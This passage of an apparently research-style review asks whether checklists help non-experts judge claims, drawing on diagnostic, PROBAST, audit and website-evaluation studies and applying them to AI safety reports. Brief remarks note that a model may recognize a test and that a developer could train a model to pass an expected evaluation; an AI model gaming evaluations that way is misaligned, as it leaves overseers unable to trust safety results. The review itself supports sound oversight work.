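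In earlier tests, this program had suggested the right diagnosis in about 89% of cases. Its failure to help here suggests that giving doctors a list containing the right diagnosis does not always improve their judgment. Perhaps the doctors had already thought of the likely diagnoses, or the senior doctors who discussed every case caught the mistakes. The measure of quality was also indirect. Reviewers who examined the records of 50 patients with such signs found a missed chance to make the right diagnosis in only 54%.

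### Who benefits

Checklists most clearly helped people who were already good at the task. In *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions*, Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer (2013) tested 15 cardiology fellows who had been reading ECGs for 8 to 11 years. The fellows read 12 difficult ECGs, then checked six of their readings without a checklist and six with one. The checklist steps were to calculate the heart rate, confirm the rhythm, and look for enlarged chambers, poor blood supply and abnormal intervals.

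The fellows corrected 19% of their errors with the checklist and 2% without it. They also spent longer checking with the checklist (63 seconds compared with 35) and always did the check without it first, so extra time and practice may explain some of the gain. The fellows surely knew every item on the list already, so the checklist apparently helped them apply that knowledge consistently.

A later study, *Finding and fixing mistakes* by Sibbald, De Bruin and van Merrienboer, compared 44 clinicians who ranged from novices to experts. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* (2019) reports that novices gained more than experts in that study, whereas the early ECG and heart examination studies found a similar relative benefit at every level. The 2019 paper's own experiment found no significant benefit for either novices or experienced doctors, possibly because its ECGs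 were easier. The fellows in 2013 had made almost three times as many errors per ECG, so there were more errors to correct with the checklist.

Even the novices in these studies were clinicians who could read an ECG. In *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues (2026) tested doctors working outside their specialty by asking 31 primary care pediatricians in Spain's Balearic Islands to read ten children's ECGs, five of which showed a risk of sudden cardiac death. Seventeen, chosen at random, had a checklist of ten warning signs and the disorders each might indicate.

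| Measure | With the checklist | Without the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ECGs flagged | 73% | 79% |
| Other ECGs wrongly flagged | 17% | 20% |
| d' (calculated from these shares) | 1.57 | 1.65 |

None of these differences is significant. The checklist made the pediatricians neither better at telling dangerous ECGs from the rest nor more suspicious.

The checklist named four of the five dangerous conditions in the test, so it usually contained the answer, unlike the Berlin list at its worst. But an item about an abnormally deep wave helps only a reader who can find the wave and measure it correctly. Costa-Orvay and colleagues suggest that a checklist may not be enough when the main problem is a lack of specialist expertise. The study included too few pediatricians to rule out a modest benefit.

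These results mostly fit the prediction that checklists help people who can answer the items but would not reliably think of all of them. The Berlin students could recognize many of the illnesses once they saw the names, and the cardiology fellows could carry out every check. The pediatricians may have lacked the skill that the list required.

In a 2013 study listed in AHRQ's table, a checklist for examining the heart raised residents' accuracy from 46% to 51%, but only if they could get more information while using it. An item that prompts a doctor to listen again for a murmur is useless once the patient has left. Similarly, an item that calls for more detail can't help a judge who has only a company's summary of a safety test.

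### From patients to AI claims

*An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation* (McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) tested a checklist for people using the output of an AI system. Fourteen radiographers read five sets of X-rays on which an AI system had marked the areas it focused on. They then read the same X-rays again with a checklist that covered bones, joints, soft tissues and the AI's output.

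Three radiographers became less accurate and none became more accurate. Average accuracy fell from 73% to 67%, but this was a difference of four readings out of 70 and was not significant. Six people became more confident and six became less confident. The three whose accuracy fell all became less confident.

The researchers used only X-rays that the AI had read correctly, although it was right on 57% of the wider collection. The experiment could therefore show whether the checklist made people doubt correct readings, but not whether it helped them catch the AI's mistakes.

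The Berlin experiment suggests that a bench card for AI safety claims should name specific faults, since general advice to think again would probably help less. An official might use it to check whether the company tested an older version of the model, made too little effort to bring out a dangerous ability, or used test questions that the model had seen in training. But the card can include only known faults, and AI systems change much faster than the causes of breathlessness. An official with an outdated list might spend more time on a report, miss a new kind of fault and still feel surer of the result.

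The usefulness of even a current list would depend on what its user knows. The Berlin students had more than three years of medical training and could interpret the tests they ordered, and the pediatricians knew how to read an ECG. A judge who reads "The model may have recognized the test" knows what fault to look for but probably can't tell from the test records whether it occurred. The list might be more useful as a set of questions for a neutral expert with access to the records.

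## Whether checklists for prediction models identify the weak ones

Medicine also has checklists for judging published claims, including claims about AI. A prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates how likely a person is to have or develop a disease. QR4, for example, estimates a person's chance of a cardiovascular event within ten years. Developers report how well their model predicts, and readers have to decide whether to believe the figure. Other researchers may later test the model on new patients and find out whether it predicts as well as reported. AI safety claims seldom get such a clear test, so prediction models provide the closest evidence on whether a checklist can identify the claims that will fail.

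### How PROBAST works

The best-known of these checklists is PROBAST (Prediction model Risk Of Bias Assessment Tool), which Wolff, Moons and colleagues introduced in 2019. Risk of bias is the chance that a study's design makes its reported result misleading. PROBAST has 20 questions in four domains. The table lists one question from each domain, in simplified wording, with a guess at what a reader would need to answer it.

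| Domain | Sample question | What a reader would need |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Do the people in the data represent those the model is for? | Knowledge of the disease and its patients |
| Predictors | Will doctors have this information at the moment they use the model? | Knowledge of how a clinic works |
| Outcome | Did the people recording the outcome do so without knowing the predictors? | A clear statement in the paper |
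| Analysis | Were there enough patients? | Statistics |

The reader answers each question "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", and "yes" is always the favorable answer. A "no" is a warning, and the reader decides whether it is serious enough to make the domain high risk. A study is rated low risk overall if all four domains are low risk, and normally high risk if any domain is high risk. Otherwise it is rated "unclear".

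Some users are stricter than this. In *Machine learning-based prediction models for severe Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia in Chinese children* (2026), the reviewers rated a domain low risk only if it passed every question. Under that rule, a study that fails even one of the 20 questions can't be rated low risk overall.

Wolff and colleagues wrote PROBAST mainly for people doing systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the research on a question. They expected a review team to need expertise in both the medical subject and research methods.

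### The version for AI

Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) updated the checklist in *PROBAST+AI* to cover machine learning as well as traditional statistics. They chose the questions through three rounds of surveys, with about 95 to 144 respondents each, and a meeting of 26 people.

The biggest change in PROBAST+AI is that it has 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 separate questions about how someone tested it. Whether a test result is trustworthy depends on how carefully the test was done, not on how well the model was built. The same separation would be useful in reading an AI safety report, because a developer's account of careful training is no evidence that the safety tests were sound.

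Some of the new questions are about problems common in machine learning, such as data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during development and makes its performance look better than it is. All four domains now include questions about fairness, such as whether the data represent the groups of people the model will serve.

Moons and colleagues also suggest the checklist for a wider audience, including AI companies, policymakers, regulators who review medical software, and health professionals deciding whether to buy a model. Many of these people are not experts in statistics. A hospital manager, for example, could hardly answer the question about whether researchers who used resampling, a way of reusing data to test a model, repeated every development step each time. The paper explains how specialists agreed on the questions, but it reports no test of whether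 the wider audience can answer them.

### A test on new patients

*Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)* (Venema, Wessler and colleagues, 2021) is the largest test of PROBAST's validity. It used a registry of 1,382 models for heart disease, stroke and related conditions. Researchers had tested only 556 of these on new patients, so readers could judge the other 60% only from the original study.

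The full checklist took up to an hour per model, so the team chose six questions that specialists thought most relevant to performance on new patients, five of them from the analysis domain. One is about events per variable, which is the number of patients who had the outcome divided by the number of predictors in the model. A model with 15 predictors and data on 30 strokes has only two events per variable. It will probably overfit, which means it will fit accidental patterns in those data and predict better for the patients used to build it than for new ones.

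The team measured discrimination, which is how well a model separates people who develop the outcome from those who don't. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing. The change on new patients is the gain or loss as a share of the original advantage over guessing:

change = [(new AUC − 0.5) − (original AUC − 0.5)] / (original AUC − 0.5)

A model that falls from 0.70 to 0.60 has lost 0.10 of its original 0.20 above 0.50, so the change is −50%. A validation is one test of a model on new patients, and some models had several.

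| Risk of bias | Models | Validations with both AUCs | Median change | Middle half of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 527 (95%) | 1,113 | −11.7% | −33.3% to 2.6% |
| Low | 20 (4%) | 28 | −0.9% | −6.2% to 4.2% |
| Unclear | 9 (2%) | 6 | −13.3% | −25.7% to −4.1% |

An original AUC of 0.80 would typically fall to 0.765 for a model at high risk of bias and to 0.797 for one at low risk. After adjustment for other differences between the studies, the gap between high- and low-risk models was 16.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 27.6). That is a difference in AUC of about 0.02 for a model that started at 0.60 and 0.07 for one that started at 0.90. A high-risk rating on the checklist therefore predicts a larger fall in AUC, though the typical difference is modest.

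This measure assesses whether a reported figure was right, not whether the model is good. A model that falls from 0.90 to 0.80 loses 25% on this measure, while one that stays at 0.60 loses nothing, but the first is still much more useful. A hospital choosing a model would need to know both the figure and how far to trust it. Venema and colleagues also could not analyze whether the models' probabilities were accurate, because too few studies reported this in a usable form.

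Models also lost more performance when the new patients differed from the original ones. The median loss was 17% for clearly different groups and 8% for closely matched ones. None of the six questions covers this, but the note to proposed Rule 707 includes an item about validation in similar circumstances, which addresses the same concern. These results are a good reason to keep that item, even if a judge needs help to apply it.

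A 2022 study of models for traumatic brain injury, by a group that included some of the same researchers, found a similar pattern. On new patients, models with a low risk of bias gained a median of 8% in discrimination across 149 validations, while high-risk models lost a median of 18% across 45. The study has many more validations of low-risk models than the heart study, but all four low-risk models came from two papers, so anything else those papers had in common could explain their success. Good methods alone also can't explain why a model does better on new patients than on the patients it was developed on. A more likely reason is that some of the new groups were more varied, which makes patients easier to tell apart.

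### A list that nearly everything fails

PROBAST ratings are informative, but they will seldom differ between the models a user is comparing. If a hospital compares two models picked at random from the 556, there is a 90% chance that both are high risk. With five models, there is an 83% chance that none is low risk. The checklist then gives the hospital no reason to prefer one, even though high-risk models vary widely. They lost no discrimination in more than a quarter of their validations, and lost a third or more of it in another quarter.

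Signal detection theory can separate sensitivity from skepticism here too. Suppose a user believes only the figures for low-risk models, and a figure counts as sound if the model lost no more than 6.2% on new patients. Three-quarters of the validations of low-risk models meet that standard, compared with between a quarter and a half of those of high-risk models. The user would accept between 4% and 7% of the sound figures and about 1% of the flawed ones. That gives a d' between about 0.45 and 0.9, which is moderate sensitivity. The cut-off, c, is about 2, so this user is far more skeptical than the suspicious reader in the example of 100 claims, whose c was 0.26. These numbers are rough because they depend on only 28 validations of low-risk models.

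So many models get high ratings mainly because a single failure can be enough for one. In the team's first sample of 102 models, between 39% and 77% failed each of the five analysis questions. If half of all models fail each of five unrelated questions, only 3% pass all five. Even if 90% pass each of 20 unrelated questions, only 12% pass all 20.

PROBAST may fail most prediction models because most are badly made. There is plenty of evidence that they are, including a review of 145 COVID-19 models that rated every one at high risk of bias. But a user who knows that about 95% of models fail could reject them all without reading them. Venema and colleagues accept that the high failure rate may partly reflect the tool's limitations.

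Counting the failed questions would preserve more information than the overall rating does. Models that failed fewer of the six questions generally lost less discrimination, and Venema and colleagues suggest exploring an "intermediate" category. Single questions can also divide models much more evenly than the overall rating. In *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning*, a review of cancer models, 76% of 152 models passed the question about suitable data sources. A plain count would still have the weakness Scriven saw in summed scores, since serious data leakage can make a figure worthless no matter how many other questions a study passes. One solution would be to let any of a few such flaws disqualify a study and to count the rest.

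A template for AI safety reports could also easily give nearly every report the same rating, because few reports will satisfy every item on a long list. If one gap is enough for the worst rating, a developer with five gaps would not improve its rating by closing four of them. An agency could check for this problem with little work by trying a draft template on existing reports. If nearly all of them got the same rating, the template would need a finer scale.

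### Low agreement and high agreement

Studies of agreement between PROBAST users seem to contradict each other. In *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias*, Langenhuijsen, Janse and colleagues (2023) collected 139 systematic reviews that had used PROBAST. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.04 to 0.26 for the four domains and from −0.14 to 0.49 for individual questions.

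A later study analyzed 2,167 assessments of 760 COVID-19 models by 27 pairs of assessors. Agreement on the overall rating was 0.82 for studies that developed models and 0.78 for studies that validated them. These figures are higher than the 2023 figures partly because the 2023 figures are for domains and questions. In the later study, agreement on domains and questions was lower than agreement on the overall rating.

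The two studies also used different statistics. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is high when nearly every rating is the same, so kappa can be low even though two people rarely disagree. The later study used PABAK, a version of kappa that adjusts for this. With two possible ratings, PABAK is twice the observed agreement minus 1, however common each rating is. The table shows two invented cases in which two readers each rate 100 models.

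| | Most models rated high | Half rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers say high | 87 | 45 |
| Both readers say low | 3 | 45 |
| Readers disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The first case closely resembles the heart study, in which two reviewers agreed on 90% of overall ratings before discussion but had a kappa of 0.33. Their PABAK would have been about 0.80, almost the same as in the COVID-19 study, so the choice of statistic could account for much of the apparent contradiction.

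PABAK is suitable for a court that wants to know how often two readers would reach the same verdict, while kappa is more useful to someone looking for the few good models. If the disagreements in the first case are evenly split, each reader calls eight models low risk, but they agree on only three of them.

High agreement on an overall rating can also come from the scoring rule. Two people who each answered five questions by tossing a coin, and rated a model high risk if any answer was "no", would agree on the overall rating 94% of the time, for a PABAK of 0.88. The experts in the COVID-19 study surely did better than coin tosses, but we can't tell that from their agreement on the overall rating. Agreement on individual questions is better evidence, and a regulator would need it anyway to tell a company what to fix.

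Planning probably also improved agreement. The COVID-19 assessors were specialists who all worked on models for one disease, and they had agreed in advance how to handle certain questions. The researchers also credit well-structured meetings where pairs settled their differences. They calculated agreement before those meetings, so a meeting could only have improved agreement on models the pair rated later. The meetings changed answers to individual questions but never an overall rating.

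### Training the raters

An experiment on melanoma models suggests that raters' preparation matters a great deal. In *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) had six epidemiologists, dermatologists and public health specialists rate 42 studies. None of them had used PROBAST before, and two had never assessed a study's risk of bias.

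For the first 20 studies, the raters had only the published guidance. They then went through every item together, spent two four-hour meetings settling their disagreements, and wrote a manual with rules for melanoma studies. After that they rated the other 22.

| Rating | Agreement before training | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome domain | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Analysis domain | 0.10 | 0.29 |
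| Overall | 0.07 | 0.48 |

These figures are for Gwet's AC1, another statistic that does not fall just because one rating is common, so lopsided ratings can't explain the low initial agreement. Agreement in the other two domains hardly changed. Agreement in the analysis domain improved but remained poor, and that domain causes most of the high ratings in the heart study. It also requires the most expertise, whereas the outcome is easy to assess because melanoma has a standard diagnosis.

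All six raters received the training, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The raters also became more likely to match the group's consensus, which Kaiser and colleagues take as a sign that the consensus was correct. This is weak evidence, because the raters had helped write the rules it was based on. Kaiser and colleagues note that a different group could train together and settle on a different standard.

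The manual's rules were specific to melanoma studies, and the raters could write them only after working through 20 examples. An agency that wants consistent ratings of AI safety reports should expect to do similar work for each kind of test, and to repeat it as the tests change.

### Ratings by non-experts

No published study seems to have directly compared non-experts' PROBAST ratings with experts', but a test of a related checklist, AMSTAR-PF, included people with less experience. AMSTAR-PF is for judging systematic reviews of prognostic factors, which are characteristics associated with how a disease turns out. In *Agreement testing of AMSTAR-PF, a tool for quality appraisal of systematic reviews* (2026), Henry, O'Connell and colleagues asked 14 people, from undergraduates to clinicians, to rate the same eight reviews. After the first two, each review took about 34 minutes to rate.

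Agreement on the overall rating was 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.62). The participants also worked in pairs, and partners gave the same overall rating 61% of the time and were no more than one category apart 95% of the time. The 95% is high partly because the scale has only four categories, so two people choosing at random would be that close 63% of the time. Agreement between different pairs was also 0.46, so there is no sign that working in pairs made the ratings more consistent, though the estimate is very uncertain.

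Henry and colleagues conclude that the tool has "clear utility". But their main figures combine all 14 participants, so readers can't tell from them whether the undergraduates' ratings resembled the clinicians'. The study also had no external measure of which reviews were right.

In the heart study, research assistants without doctoral-level training in medicine or statistics rated the 556 models, spending about 15 minutes on each, and their ratings predicted how well the models performed on new patients. This is the best evidence that non-specialists can use such a checklist to identify weak claims. But the assistants were experienced, worked at a center for prediction research, and had detailed instructions, advantages that most judges and officials don't have.

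It is also unclear how closely the assistants' ratings matched those of specialists. A separate reviewer applied the full checklist to the 29 models the assistants had rated low or unclear, and changed only one rating. No one did the same for the 527 models rated high. Overall agreement would be a poor test here, because rating every model "high" in the earlier sample of 102 would have matched the specialists' consensus 98 times.

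An agency could save time by dividing the work the same way. A later study by Langenhuijsen and others also recommends using a short form for every study and the full checklist only for those rated as having a low or unclear risk of bias. For the 556 models, this would take about 170 hours instead of up to 556. But nobody would recheck a sound study that failed the short form by mistake. For AI safety claims, an agency should also have a specialist recheck a random sample of the failures.

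Some research teams already collect the data for a direct comparison. *Demographic Profiles and Methodologies Used in the Generation and Validation* is a 2026 plan for a review of equations that predict how much energy the body uses at rest. Under the plan, the lead investigators will check research assistants' first PROBAST ratings against their own. Publishing such comparisons would show which questions the assistants get wrong.

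Researchers could also run a test with officials. They could choose models from the heart registry so that half had kept their discrimination on new patients and half had lost a third or more of it. They could give officials the original papers, with or without the six questions, and ask which figures they believe and how sure they are. Since the results on new patients are already known, the researchers could calculate both d' and Brier scores.

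## Checklists used on claims made by interested parties

The developers of a prediction model want it to look good, but few have much to gain by writing their papers around PROBAST. For an AI company, a product launch or a lawsuit may depend on how it does on a regulator's checklist, and the company can usually read the checklist before it writes its report. Auditors have long worked under similar conditions. A company's managers prepare the accounts that auditors check, and dishonest managers have a fair idea of what the auditors will look for.

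### Lists of warning signs

Many audit firms give their staff a "red flag" questionnaire, which lists circumstances that often accompany fraud, such as heavy debt or executives whose pay depends on ambitious sales targets. The list ought to help, because fraud is so rare that most auditors can't learn to recognize it from experience, as Hayes (2006) notes in *An examination of the factors that influence an auditor's decision*.

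In 1989, the accounting researcher Karen Pincus tested a questionnaire for assessing fraud risk, using one case with fraud and one without. Wood summarizes the results in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*. In the case without fraud, the questionnaire did not significantly affect auditors' ratings of fraud risk. In the fraud case, auditors who used it rated the risk lower than those who did not.

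If the questionnaire had only made auditors less suspicious, it should have lowered both ratings. It seems to have lowered only the rating that should have been high, so it probably reduced the auditors' sensitivity. This isn't certain, because auditors who already consider an honest company low risk have less room to lower their rating. The questionnaire did work as a reminder. According to Hayes, auditors who had it gathered warning signs more completely and uniformly than the others. Like the doctors who coded the Hodgkin's biopsies, they collected useful information but used it poorly.

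For *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, Asare and Wright (2004) gave 69 auditors a real fraud case from an enforcement action by the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission. Auditors with a standard risk checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than auditors without one. The experiment didn't include an honest company for comparison, so it can't show whether the checklist made auditors worse at telling fraudulent companies from honest ones or just less suspicious overall.

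The auditors also planned their next steps, and those who received a standard program of audit procedures designed less effective plans, by the standards of a panel of experts, than those who received none. They were also no more willing to consult a fraud specialist. Auditors who rated the risk higher did not plan better procedures, but they were more likely to want a specialist's help. For a judge or official, too, the most useful response to a suspicious technical claim is often to ask an expert, and a checklist that makes them less suspicious could stop them from asking.

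### What a blank box means

Pincus suggested that auditors without the questionnaire may have focused on bad signs, while those with it weighed good, neutral and bad signs together. She also thought the questionnaire might have led auditors to consider fewer relevant facts, which is hard to reconcile with the more complete search that Hayes describes.

Wood offers another explanation. A list of warning signs gives less experienced auditors a picture of a typical fraud, and they compare the company with that picture. Any detail that doesn't match makes the company seem more honest, even if the detail has nothing to do with fraud.

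To test this, Wood asked 140 senior auditors, with about three years' experience on average, to rate the risk of fraud at a fictional publisher of college textbooks. In the high-risk version, managers' pay depended on aggressive sales goals and the chief executive's relatives filled several seats on the board. In the low-risk version, managers received plain salaries and six of the seven directors were outsiders. Some auditors had a checklist with 19 yes-or-no items. Some also read irrelevant facts, for example that the company had eliminated one of its 11 holidays. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 9.

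| Materials | Low-risk company | High-risk company | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist, relevant facts only | 5.58 | 7.00 | 1.42 |
| Checklist, irrelevant facts added | 4.82 | 6.50 | 1.68 |
| No checklist, relevant facts only | 5.61 | 6.07 | 0.46 |
| No checklist, irrelevant facts added | 5.37 | 6.60 | 1.23 |

Wood concludes that the checklist impaired judgment, because irrelevant facts lowered ratings by an average of 0.63 points among auditors who had it and raised them by 0.15 among those who didn't. The difference between these effects is significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.04), which ignores differences in the unexpected direction, but not on the more usual two-sided test (p is about 0.08).

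The last column of the table favors the checklist. Auditors who had it rated the high-risk company 1.55 points above the low-risk one on average, compared with 0.85 points for the others. The difference isn't statistically significant either (two-sided p is about 0.11), but it is nearly as strong as the result Wood emphasizes. Auditors with the checklist also rated the high-risk company about 0.4 points higher than the others did, so the experiment did not replicate the earlier finding that a checklist makes a high-risk company look safer.

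The checklist had an advantage here because it included items on aggressive sales goals and control by a small group, the signs that distinguished the high-risk company. A manager who had read the list could have replaced the relatives on the board with friends to make that control less obvious.

### Combining the signs

In most fraud experiments, auditors have combined the warning signs in their heads, which Dawes would consider the weak step. Eining, Jones and Loebbecke (1997), in *Reliance on Decision Aids*, compared a checklist with two aids that do more of the combining. One was a statistical model that suggested a fraud risk rating. The other was an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning. The researchers had designed it to involve users more so that they would rely on it.

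Auditors with the expert system were best at distinguishing levels of fraud risk, followed by those with the statistical model. Those with the checklist did no better than those with no aid, as van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker (2013) point out in *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments*. Auditors who used the expert system also chose more consistent audit actions afterwards than those who used the model. So using a formula to combine the signs helps, and it helps more if people are willing to use the result.

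Hogan, Rezaee and colleagues' 2008 review, *Financial statement fraud*, is one source of the common view that fraud checklists do more harm than good. Boritz and Timoshenko (2014) reply in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing* that some of the criticism applies to generic lists whose answers individual auditors combined by their own judgment. They recommend tailoring the list to the client and the task, and combining the answers with a formal model. The results for the statistical model support using a formal model. Discussion may also help, since *The Impact Of Groups And Decision Aid Reliance On Fraud Risk Assessment* (2010) reports better decisions by groups that used an aid listing fraud risk factors.

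Some simpler aids have worked. Van Rinsum and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which auditors with a questionnaire found more weaknesses in a company's internal controls, such as its rules about who may approve payments. Weak controls are usually oversights, whereas people who commit fraud try to hide it. That may be why a reminder is enough to find weak controls but not fraud.

A statistical model of fraud is possible because many frauds have come to light and researchers can compare the companies that committed them with honest ones. Researchers have no comparable collection of AI safety claims that turned out to be true or false. An agency could use Dawes's equal weights in the meantime, but it would still have to guess which items predict a flawed claim.

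### When the claimant has read the list

Even a good checklist item loses value once claimants adapt to it. Suppose a warning sign appears in 60% of flawed safety reports and 20% of sound ones. A reader who doesn't find the sign should halve the odds that the report is flawed, because the sign is missing from 40% of flawed reports and 80% of sound ones. If a report has none of five independent signs like this, the odds fall to 1/32 of what they were. A reader who started at even odds would then put the chance of a flaw at about 3%.

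Now suppose that developers with flawed claims read the list and remove half of the signs from their reports. Each sign now appears in only 30% of flawed reports, so its absence multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. A report with none of the five signs has a 34% chance of being flawed. Readers who still relied on the old figures would be 97% sure that such a report was sound, when the actual chance is about 66%.

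The experiment by van Rinsum and colleagues shows how accounts can satisfy a checklist without being sound. They wrote two cases about a fictional company with the help of experienced practitioners. In one, the company used a loss on a patent to lower the current year's income and build a hidden reserve. In the other, it counted revenue from a construction contract in a way that raised the current year's income. Both methods were aggressive, but neither explicitly broke an accounting standard.

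The participants were 55 auditors from a Big Four firm in the Netherlands. Some first completed a disclosure checklist taken from one in use, with 14 items for the first case and 11 for the second. Each item covered only whether the accounts disclosed a particular fact, so the answers had no bearing on whether the method was acceptable. The accounts disclosed everything on the checklist that applied to them.

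Auditors who had completed the checklist rated the first method's acceptability at 6.2 on an 11-point scale and the second's at 5.8. The other auditors rated both at 4.2. The two groups were about equally comfortable with their judgments, so the auditors with the checklist gave no sign of realizing it had affected them.

Van Rinsum and colleagues think that ticking boxes puts auditors in a less critical frame of mind, and that a good score then gives them a reason to approve the accounts. Auditors marked an average of about two items as missing in the first case and nearly three in the second, perhaps because some items did not apply. The number they marked did not correlate with how acceptable they found the accounts, which is evidence against the second part of the explanation, so completing the form may matter more than the score.

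The effect was larger when the instructions said that management had hired the auditor than when they said an independent audit committee had. *Disclosure Checklists and Auditors' Judgments of Aggressive Accounting* (2017), the published version of the study, emphasizes this result most. An evaluator hired by an AI company would be in a similar position to the auditors hired by management.

The experiment shows that people can carry over a favorable impression from a question they have answered to one they haven't. It doesn't prove that the checklist made auditors less accurate, because the researchers made the cases ambiguous on purpose and did not include cautious accounts for comparison. A favorable impression might similarly make an official who finds every required heading in a safety report more willing to accept its conclusion. The compliance checkers for the EU AI Act create a risk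 of the same mistake, and there the claimant also answers the questions.

### Leaving the page

Students often learn to judge websites with a checklist. One of the best known is CRAAP, which came from librarians at California State University, Chico. The letters stand for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Students ask when someone last updated the page, whether it names a qualified author and cites evidence, and what kind of web address it has. The owner of the site controls most of these features and can easily supply them.

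Wineburg and McGrew (2019), in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, asked 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with PhDs and 25 Stanford undergraduates to think aloud as they evaluated live websites and searched for information on issues such as bullying and the minimum wage. The historians and students tended to read vertically, staying on a site to judge it, and official-looking logos and domain names often fooled them. The fact-checkers read laterally. They glanced at the site, then opened new tabs to find what other people said about it. They reached better-supported conclusions in a fraction of the time.

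In one task, participants compared the website of the main professional body for pediatricians in the United States with that of the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that had broken away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do* reports that many historians judged the sites by features such as fonts and footnotes, and some decided that the smaller group was more reputable. Becoming more suspicious of websites in general would have helped participants little, because the hard part was telling the two apart.

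The historians' training may have led them to make this mistake. In scholarly publishing, reviewers and editors give authors a reason to cite honestly, so footnotes are a fair sign of quality. Nobody enforces honest citation on an unfamiliar website. A company's safety report can also look like a scientific paper, with citations and error bars, even if nobody outside the company has reviewed it.

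Readers who leave the page also need to search well. Stanford University (2017) reports that some historians and students read laterally but searched badly, for example by leaving out the quotation marks needed to find an exact phrase. The fact-checkers were also choosier about which search results they opened, a habit that The Stanford Daily's *Fact checkers best historians, Stanford students at judging source credibility* calls "click restraint". Knowledge of the subject can also help. McGrew's *Internet or Archive?*, a later study of a disputed historical claim, found that historians as well as fact-checkers had efficient ways to find reliable information.

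In McGrew and Wineburg's study, the historians and students judged the sites however they liked, not with an assigned checklist, and the fact-checkers had years of practice that the others lacked. Classroom trials are better evidence that people can learn lateral reading. In a study of 499 high school students that Wineburg and colleagues published in 2022, those who had six lessons on lateral reading improved more at judging online sources than students in matched classes, who had ordinary government lessons. Because the matched classes were not taught a checklist such as CRAAP, the trial does not show how much better teaching lateral reading is than teaching a checklist.

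An official could read an AI safety report laterally by looking up what outside researchers say about the tests it relies on and whether anyone has repeated them. Like Anderson's criteria for judging sources, this works better for a widely used test than for one new model's results.

People also don't always look at outside evidence when they can. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) mention an earlier study of AI answers with links to sources, in which participants opened any links only 22–28% of the time. In their own experiment, *Show me the evidence*, 208 non-experts decided whether to rely on an AI system's verdicts about factual claims. The documents behind each verdict were on the same screen, one click away, and participants rated them the most useful information they had. They used the documents less when the system also gave a written explanation. Participants still tried to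 work out how reliable the documents' sources were, even though the researchers had removed the sources' names.

An agency could place outside evidence, with its source named, next to the company's claim so that officials don't have to search for it. It might also show officials the evidence before the company's explanation, since a fluent explanation may make checking seem unnecessary.

### Making a list harder to satisfy

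Defenders of checklists can reply that claimants only have an advantage if they know the items in advance, and that agencies can change the items. Auditors sometimes count a client's stock without warning so that the client can't prepare. The usual items may not be the best ones anyway. North Carolina State University's *Study IDs Best 'Red Flags' Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud* reports that the benchmarks auditors use most often to assess fraud risk are less effective than some they use less. This may be because managers expect the common benchmarks, or because those benchmarks are worse to begin with.

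An agency can't keep everything secret, because companies need to know what the law requires of them. It could publish the standard, such as "the tests must cover long conversations", and withhold the particular conversations it will use to check.

*The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations* reports an experiment in which auditors identified more fraud risks when prompted to connect warning signs with management's goals. An official reading a safety report might similarly ask which result the company most needed for its launch, and then check the tests behind that result most carefully.

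However, a better checklist item may not help a non-expert. *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (2016) used what chief executives said in conference calls with investors. Experienced auditors were less accurate about companies that had committed fraud than about honest ones, unless the researchers first told them that negative emotion is a sign of deception. The instruction didn't help audit students, who did no better than chance, according to the University of Illinois. Mark Peecher, one of the researchers, thinks experienced auditors learn to avoid false alarms and need encouragement to voice a suspicion, while students don't yet have the skill that the instruction is meant to bring out. Most judges and officials reading a technical report would be more like the students.

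A checklist is easier for readers to use if it requires outside evidence. A company can satisfy the item "Does the report describe an outside review?" by hiring a friendly reviewer. A stricter item would cover what result an evaluator got when they repeated the main test on the released model, and whether the company had chosen or paid them. An official can read the answers without training, and a company with a flawed claim can't satisfy the item by rewriting its report. The company could still train a model to do well on a test it expects the evaluator to use, so the evaluator would have to vary the questions.

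## Studies of people reading AI safety documents

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a checklist helps non-experts judge AI safety cases, audits or risk reports. The closest evidence comes from specialists who reviewed one real safety case, from interviews with safety engineers, and from experiments on how labels and explanations affect the public's trust in AI.

### What a direct test would require

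In a direct test, people without training in AI would read safety documents of known quality, and only some of the readers would have a checklist. The main difficulty is getting documents of known quality. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) suggests planting errors in analyses that someone has already verified. The errors could include leakage between training and test data, an inappropriate statistical test, or a plus sign that should be a minus. As in the experiments with judges, the result would depend on which errors the researchers planted, so the test should include some that the checklist names and some that it doesn't.

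Researchers could also invent the AI system. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), laypeople and specialists saw a performance score and an explanation for a hypothetical model, then chose one of five answers from "recommend" to "reject". Because the models were fictional, the researchers could control how good each one was. An invented safety report would allow the same control, but it would have to be short enough for volunteers to finish.

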